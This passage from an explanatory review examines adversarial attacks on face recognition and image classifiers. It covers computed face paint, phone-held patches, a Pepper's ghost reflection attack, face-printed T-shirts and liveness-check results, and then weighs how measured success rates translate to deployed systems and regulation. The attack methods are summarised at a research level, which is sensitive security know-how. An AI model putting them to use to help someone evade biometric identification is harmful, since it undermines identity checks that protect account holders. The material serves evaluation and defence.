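*Adversarial Camouflage* tested face paint on 20 people, comparing computed stripes and chevrons with a random pattern and with bare faces. The study used 1,120 photographs, taken in five poses and at two distances, and measured how often each of ten models recognised two photographs as the same person. The models matched 99.5% of pairs with no paint, 94.9% with the random pattern, 82.8% with the computed stripes and 80.2% with the computed chevrons. Paint alone therefore accounts for about 5 points of the drop seen with the chevrons, and the computed design for about another 15.

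A simulation had predicted a much larger effect. When an image generator added the same chevrons to photographs of 32 people, the ten models matched only 26% of pairs on average. With real paint, the two FaceNet models still failed on about half of the pairs, but all three transformer models matched more than 90%. The simulation did predict which patterns would work better, so it is useful for choosing a pattern but not for estimating how much protection it gives. The photographs were sharp and evenly lit, and each person's were all taken on the same day, so they were easier to match than images from a street camera would be.

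In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) attacked a commercial face recognition camera without knowing what model it used. Volunteers held a phone near the mouth, showing a patch computed on three open models. For each method of making patches, five volunteers tried five patches each, five times per patch, for a total of 125 trials. The camera failed to identify the volunteer in 56% of trials with a smoothed patch and 48% with an unsmoothed one. Three older kinds of patch, shown on the same phone, succeeded in 24% to 28% of trials.

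The new patches probably work better than the old ones on this camera. The difference between 56% and 48% is only ten trials and could easily be chance. Leonenkova and colleagues mention that the camera still recognised people who held up a blank screen or a random pattern, which suggests that the computed pattern matters, but they give no figures.

### Is there a live face in front of the camera?

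A presentation attack is anything that someone puts in front of a biometric sensor in order to interfere with the system. A printed photograph, a video on a screen and a silicone mask are common examples. Presentation attack detection, often called a liveness check, tries to recognise them from such signs as paper texture, screen patterns, missing depth or a lack of natural movement. An international standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, defines the usual error rates:

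- **APCER** is the share of attack presentations that the liveness check accepts as genuine.
- **BPCER** is the share of genuine presentations that it rejects as attacks.
- **IAPAR** is the share of impersonation attempts that the system accepts as the target person.

An impostor has to pass both the liveness check and the matcher. If the check accepts 10% of attacks, the matcher accepts 90% of the same attacks, and their errors are independent, 9% get through both. A high success rate against a matcher alone is therefore weak evidence of how an attack would do against a system with a good liveness check. Adversarial glasses and face paint are a different problem for the check, because the attacker's live face is in front of the camera.

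Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, tested an attack that they say gets past both parts. It uses Pepper's ghost, a 19th-century stage illusion in which a pane of glass reflects an image into the audience's view. In the attack, the reflection lays another person's face over the attacker's before the light reaches the camera. The method needs no optimised pattern or access to the model.

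The test used one video of each of 100 faces, and the researchers sampled 8,482 frames at different strengths of reflection. The table gives the results for five matchers at a false match rate of 1%, which is far higher than identity checks normally allow.

| Matcher | Frames accepted as another person | Frames accepted as the reflected person | Videos with at least one accepted frame |
|---|---|---|---|
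| MagFace | 0.04% | 0% | 2 of 100 |
| VGG-Face | 2.84% | 2.84% | 19 of 100 |
| AdaFace | 5.52% | 5.52% | 22 of 100 |
| buffalo_l | 7.26% | 7.26% | 27 of 100 |
| ArcFace | 13.67% | 0% | 81 of 100 |

ArcFace never matched a frame to the reflected person, although it looks the most vulnerable. Nearly all of its errors matched the blended face to someone in neither picture. An attacker could not choose that person, so these errors are not targeted impersonations. The figures for AdaFace and buffalo_l are better evidence that a reflection can produce a match to a person the attacker chose, at least in some frames.

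The liveness results are harder to interpret because no living person took part. Fitzsimmons and Czajka displayed the attackers' faces on a laptop and photographed the screen. They set three liveness models to reject 1% of genuine presentations. With the reflection at full strength, the models accepted between 80% and 95% of the attack frames as live, compared with between 90% and 95% without any reflection.

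A liveness check should reject a face on a laptop screen, so all three models had already failed before the reflection was added. Adding it left one model's acceptance rate almost unchanged and lowered the other two models' rates by about 6 and 10 points. The test shows that these models miss faces on this screen, but it cannot show that a reflection fools a working check. Fitzsimmons and Czajka argue that using living subjects would not change their conclusions, partly because the matchers recognised the faces on the screen and the liveness models rarely flagged them. The first reason is fair for the matchers, but the second is a sign that the liveness models were not working. A convincing test would film living people with and without the reflection, using a liveness model that reliably rejects screens.

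### Ordinary faces on T-shirts

A T-shirt with a face printed on it is an even simpler attack. Glasses and patches exploit errors in the matcher, but the T-shirt can work even when the matcher identifies the printed face correctly, because the system has already treated that face as the wearer's own. A more accurate matcher doesn't fix this and may recognise the printed face more reliably.

*Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026) used 100 shirts printed with computer-generated faces. Eight people took part, and at least two wore each shirt in eight scenarios, such as looking to one side, wearing a face mask or covering the face with their hands, which produced 1,608 attack images. Three face detectors located the printed face more than 99% of the time on average. A 2023 study of these shirts reported an impostor attack presentation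 accept rate (IAPAR) of about 99% for two recognition systems when the shirt showed the same picture as the identity document.

The 99% applies once the system has selected the printed face. In most scenarios, the programs also detected the wearer's real face at least 96% of the time, and a system that detects two faces may select the real one or raise an alarm. Covering the real face with the hands cut its detection rate to 8%, but a guard at a border gate would probably notice this, so the attack is most plausible where nobody is watching.

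Liveness checks that examine only the cropped face did poorly on these shirts. The best of five methods in the 2023 study had an error rate of about 12.5% with the cut-off set so that APCER and BPCER were equal. Ibsen and colleagues propose checking the whole image instead. Their method flags an image if the top of the person is too far from the lowest face. It separated all the attack images from 152 genuine ones, which came from 19 people in the same eight scenarios.

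The perfect score comes from one room with a plain white wall, and the check assumes that only one person is in view and that the printed face is at chest height. Ibsen and colleagues note that someone could get past the check by holding the shirt up in front of their own face, and suggest adding an ordinary liveness check for that case. This attacker would lose the shirt's main advantage over a paper photograph, which is not having to hold it up to the camera.

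## What does a measured success rate say about a deployed system?

A measured success rate shows how often one attack worked on one set of inputs under one set of rules. How often attackers succeed against a system in use also depends on how many of them try, how many attempts each gets, and what other safeguards could keep a wrong label from causing harm. By early 2023, researchers searching a large public database of AI incidents had found no case involving a computed adversarial example. Criminals defeated face verification in a Chinese fraud worth $77 million, but they used stolen photographs and deepfakes.

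### What the rate depends on besides the model

At least five conditions affect the result as much as the model does:

- The budget sets how far the attacker may change the image. *RobustBench* ranks CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, and a different ε can give a different order.
- The attacker may know everything about the model or almost nothing. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, cite tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full access.
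- The choice of images or people can matter more than the attack. One face attack that used only transfer succeeded on up to 48% of targets from one dataset and almost none from another.
- The number of tries can turn a low rate into a high one.
- The rest of the system may stop an attack that fools the model, for example with a strict match threshold, a liveness check or a person who looks at the picture.

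Papers rarely vary all of these. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) found that 12 of the 22 robustness papers it counted at three leading conferences had results for only one perturbation threshold.

Success rates from different papers often measure different things. The 84.8% for stickers on a stop sign is a share of video frames, all showing one sign. The 6.7% for commercial cars is a share of combinations of attack, substitute model, car and sign. The 93.9% for generated faces is a share of target people at one service's default threshold. These percentages therefore can't be used to rank the three attacks.

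### A hundred tries at 1%

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A 1% success rate should therefore give little reassurance to an operator who allows unlimited attempts.

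Attempts on a real system are seldom independent. A model without random components gives the same output every time it receives the same image, so resending a failed image 100 times doesn't help. The 1% may also be an average over very different targets. Suppose one account in 100 always accepts the attacker's image and the other 99 never do. An attacker who wants to get into one particular account has a 1% chance of success, however many times they try, but an attacker who tries all 100 accounts is certain to get into one.

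Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. Query attacks use each answer to improve the next attempt, so the chance of success rises as the attack continues. Once an image works, it usually keeps working until the operator changes the model, so reusing it can raise the attacker's success rate from 1% to close to 100%.

### Thirty frames at 95%

Suppose a pattern on a jacket hides its wearer from a camera in 95% of video frames, and the system needs only one frame to detect the wearer. If the frames are independent, the chance of staying hidden in all of 30 frames is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. The pattern would have to work in about 99.8% of frames to raise that chance to 95%.

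But neighbouring frames look nearly alike, so failures tend to come in runs. If the 30 frames show only three distinct views, and every frame in a view gives the same result, the chance that the pattern works in all 30 rises to 0.95³, or 86%. If the pattern either works for a whole walk or not at all, the chance is 95%. The same per-frame rate is therefore compatible with anything from 21% to 95% in this example, and finding the right figure requires a test that counts whole walks.

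### Ten attacks in a million images

A hypothetical detector catches 90% of adversarial images and wrongly rejects 5% of ordinary ones. It checks a million images, of which ten are adversarial.

| | Adversarial | Ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | About 50,000 | About 50,009 |
| Accepted | 1 | About 949,990 | About 949,991 |

About one alarm in 5,600 is real. At 30 seconds per alarm, a person would need about 417 hours to check them all and find the nine attacks. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%, and with a cut-off that strict the detector would probably catch far fewer than nine attacks.

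These average counts hold even if the detector's errors are not independent, but they assume that its 90% detection rate applies to the images attackers actually send. An attacker who adapts to the detector can make that rate much lower. Errors that are not independent can also cluster. If all ten images come from one person using one method, the detector may catch all of them or none, and a few users with unusual cameras may receive most of the false alarms.

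### How common must attacks be before a robust model pays?

The share of inputs that are attacks also decides whether a more robust model is worth its extra errors. Raff and colleagues compare an ordinary model that every attack fools with a robust one that makes no more errors on attacked inputs than on ordinary ones. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy that the robust model gives up, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

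z = A · p

If a standard model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate.

The comparison is less hopeful on CIFAR-10. The best ordinary model classifies about 99.5% of unaltered images correctly, while Bartoldson and colleagues' robust model classifies 93.7% of them correctly and only 73.7% of attacked images. Raff and colleagues' simple formula leaves out that last figure. With it included, the robust model makes fewer errors overall only if more than about 7.3% of images are attacked. If an error under attack is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary one, the break-even share falls to about 0.08%. If ten images in a million are attacked, an error under attack would have to be about 7,900 times as harmful for the two models to break even.

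Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies do not need robust models yet, and should first restrict who can submit inputs, check a random sample of predictions and retrain regularly. They make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models end up in many other products. Their advice depends heavily on p, which they mostly estimate by judgement. The random checks they recommend would let an operator set a limit on p from measurements.

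### The case against small distances

Most success rates in this field come from tests in which the attacker starts from a given image and may change it only slightly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product whose attackers would face that restriction and found no compelling example.

Someone streaming a pirated boxing match can try to evade a copyright filter by cropping the video or adding a large border, because viewers will put up with either. A person banned from a building can wear any disguise that looks like an ordinary face. A thief with a stolen phone can show its camera anything. The adversarial stop sign is the standard example of the danger, but making one requires expertise, and it may not fool a given car. Knocking the sign over always hides it, and a car's designers have to plan for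 missing signs anyway because wind and accidents remove them too.

A defence that lowers clean accuracy also helps an attacker who submits unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the "test set attack". With the CIFAR-10 figures above, the attacker would need about 16 images on average to find an error by the robust model, and about 200 to find one by the ordinary model.

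They then tested Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which had withstood many attempts to break it within its L∞ budget of 0.3. Its accuracy fell to 0% when they changed only the background around each digit, without limiting the size of the change. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also caused errors, after a median of six attempts. People could still read the digits, so the network's resistance to small changes did not extend to obvious ones.

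### The case for a testable minimum

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues agree that the small-distance threat model is "highly limited" but defend it as a starting point because it is precise enough for other researchers to disprove a claim. They also argue that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers, who have more freedom.

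Their other argument applies even when no criminal is attacking the system. If a system fails once in a billion random situations, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but a search for the worst case might find it. If a determined attacker cannot make the system fail, it is also unlikely to fail by chance.

Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagreed with their paper's suggestion that a model with fewer errors overall should be harder to attack. He argued that security depends more on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. For example, FGSM images are a tiny share of all possible images, yet anyone can compute one, and it will probably fool most undefended models.

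A model's failure against tiny changes is strong evidence that it has errors an attacker can find, but it does not show that the whole system will fail. Commercial cars resisted most sticker attacks, and nothing suggests that their makers had trained the models to withstand small pixel changes. A model that withstands tiny changes will probably also resist similar ones. Wang and colleagues' L∞-trained model, for example, also did better under L2 and L1 attacks. But results on tiny changes predict little about how a model will handle masks, disguises or knocked-over signs. A test at 8/255 is therefore much more useful for comparing training methods than for estimating losses from fraud.

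### Average cases and worst cases

Another approach is to measure how often random changes cause errors. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this probabilistic robustness in *PRBench*. For each image, they estimate the probability that the label stays correct after a random change within a fixed limit, then average over the test images. They argue that many applications need only keep the risk of error acceptably low, not eliminate it.

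Zhang and colleagues trained 229 models with 13 methods. The table compares two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The researchers count all images when they measure attacks, but only images that the network first classified correctly when they measure random changes. The rows marked "all images" multiply the random-change results by clean accuracy so that they can be compared with the attack results. This leaves out any image that the network classified wrongly at first but correctly after noise was added.

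| Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 94.9% | 83.8% |
| Accuracy under AutoAttack | 0% | 46.3% |
| Random changes up to 0.03, correct images only | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| The same, all images | 92.6% | 83.5% |
| Random changes up to 0.08, correct images only | 76.2% | 97.9% |
| The same, all images | 72.3% | 82.1% |

The ordinary network withstands nearly all random changes of about 8 levels per pixel value but fails against every computed attack, so a good average-case rate does not show that a system is safe from someone who searches for errors.

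Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training usually also improves resistance to random changes, which they describe as a benefit that comes "for free". When all images are counted, the benefit is not free at the smaller noise level, because the ordinary network gives more correct answers there. The adversarially trained network gives more only when the noise is strong. Rain on a lens, for example, does not resemble the uniform noise used in this test, so an operator worried about faulty sensors would need to know what kind of noise to expect as well as how strong it is.

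### What real attackers have done

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that security teams have not prioritised defences against adversarial examples because attackers use simple tactics against machine learning systems. Apruzzese and colleagues reported in their February 2023 presentation of the work that they had found no incident in the AI Incident Database that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients.

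The researchers also obtained data from a company that detects phishing websites with deep learning. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages, which experts then had to check. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, they found tricks that attackers had used for decades.

This sample contains only pages that the detector was unsure about. A well-computed attack can make a model confidently wrong, and a page that did so would have passed as harmless and never reached the experts. The data show that old techniques still work, but they are weak evidence that nobody uses new ones.

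A 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors gives some idea of the effort an attack takes. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied on their knowledge of phishing. The winning team submitted last and the third-placed team first, so the attack with the fewest queries was not the quickest to prepare. Attack papers usually report the number of queries but not the human work. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four top security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money.

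A real attacker also has to get past more than one model. Facebook's spam filter, another of Apruzzese and colleagues' examples, has several layers that combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that depend on many queries. The filter also responds with a delay, so a spammer cannot easily tell which attempt failed or why. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) likewise treats evasion as a middle step in a longer attack, which ordinary security measures can interrupt earlier.

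### Practitioners' reports

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems. About 17% said yes, but only three people described something like an adversarial example. One reported job seekers who spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances. The other two described image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles and doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. The survey therefore contains no clear case of an attacker computing a change to an image.

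A second survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could access in their systems. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could access both the model and its inputs, which a white-box attack requires. Another 34.6% let outsiders submit inputs but not access the model, which is enough for a black-box attack.

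Practitioners often allowed few or no queries, or set no limit. About 36% allowed none, and 15.5% allowed fewer than 100. Of 11 black-box attacks from the research literature, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and only 4.8% of practitioners reported a limit in that range. Those attacks also work on systems with higher limits, and about 24% of practitioners allowed at least 1,000 queries, including 15.6% who set no limit. The respondents worked with many kinds of AI, so the figures may differ for face recognition or image services.

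### Deepfakes, masks and injected video

Raff and colleagues reviewed eight supposedly real-world attacks on machine learning, but several were academic demonstrations or weaknesses that researchers had reported to the company concerned. The clearest crime was a tax fraud in China, where a government office used face recognition to approve invoices. The fraudsters passed as other people by using deepfakes to animate stolen photographs, imitating the responses of a live person.

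Nothing in that account involves an optimised perturbation. News reports often group several methods together as attacks on face recognition, but they exploit different weaknesses:

- An optimised perturbation makes the matcher give an answer that a person looking at the picture would reject.
- A deepfake shows the target's face, so the matcher may be right about whose face it is. The failure lies in accepting the video as a live person.
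- A mask or printed photograph also shows the target's face, but has to get past the camera and the liveness check as a physical object.
- An injected video replaces the camera's signal with a file. It is a way of delivering an image, and the file can contain a deepfake or an adversarial image.

A lower attack success rate at 8/255 would not have stopped the tax fraud. Raff and colleagues suggest fingerprints, or registration in person with a cryptographic key. Injection also matters because it avoids the printing, lighting and distance effects that weaken physical attacks, so success rates from digital tests are more relevant to systems that accept injected files.

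### Are attacks rare, or do they go unnoticed?

One explanation for the lack of cases is that easier methods work well enough. Attackers who can buy a deepfake tool or use an old phishing trick have no reason to compute gradients. Raff and colleagues make the same point about hospitals, where someone who could alter a scan undetected could more easily alter the patient's record. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also concludes that adversarial examples are only one of the methods attackers can use.

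The other explanation is that nobody notices the attacks. A successful impersonation looks like an ordinary login, and an adversarial photograph can pass for an ordinary one. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), based on interviews with 28 organisations, found that practitioners lacked the tools to detect and respond to attacks on their models. Public records also depend on someone noticing. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) explains that the AI Incident Database collects cases that journalists, users and researchers submit.

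A fair number of attacks could therefore have taken place without any appearing in the database. If there had been 100, each with an independent 1% chance of being recorded, the database would have a 37% chance of containing none of them.

The first explanation has better support, because there is direct evidence of attackers succeeding with simple methods and none of hidden gradient attacks. But most of that evidence comes from spam and phishing, not from images. Apruzzese and colleagues asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026), on systems that detect network intrusions, still relied on their finding rather than a new search for cases.

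The argument that attackers will choose easier methods than optimised images may also weaken over time. It depends on these attacks requiring scarce expertise to compute, and AI agents can now write some of them. If operators also block deepfakes and stolen photographs, optimised images could become the easiest method left.

### Clothing that claims to confuse cameras

People can already buy clothing with adversarial patterns. The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend* describes two brands that make it, Cap_able in Italy and Urban Privacy in Germany. It also quotes a co-founder of a third brand, Vollebak. However, *Can fashion beat facial recognition?* (Yaacov, 2026) reports that Vollebak does not currently make clothing designed to hinder recognition.

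Some of the products have patterns meant to make software label the wearer as an animal or object. Others reflect infrared light to hide the face in glare. Urban Privacy also sells a phone pouch that blocks radio signals, which protects against tracking through the phone but not against cameras.

Even if a pattern on a jumper works as intended, it may not prevent face recognition. An object detector may label the wearer as a giraffe, but a face recognition system can still find the wearer's face in the same picture and crop the image to it, which leaves out the pattern. The Week gives no field-test results for any garment, and repeats a warning that a controlled test against one object detector cannot show what will happen in public. Yaacov reports that experts also say effectiveness varies with the system and the conditions.

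A useful field test would compare the garment with a plain one on the same people, use several current face recognition systems, and count how often someone walks all the way past a camera without being matched. Testers would also have to repeat it when the software changes. Without such results, a buyer has no good reason to rely on the clothing for anonymity. Its makers also value it as a public statement about surveillance.

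### What standards and law require

NIST published a new edition of its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning in March 2025. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and discusses adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as defences against evasion, along with their drawbacks. The guidance is voluntary and gives developers and testers common terms, but it does not set a budget, test or minimum robust accuracy.

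Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Their instructions must state how accurate they are and by what measure. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. The article sets no perturbation limit (ε) or acceptable attack success rate, so a provider has to choose a threat model and justify it.

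These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The list includes remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for wanted people. That entry excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, which is the case for many face logins.
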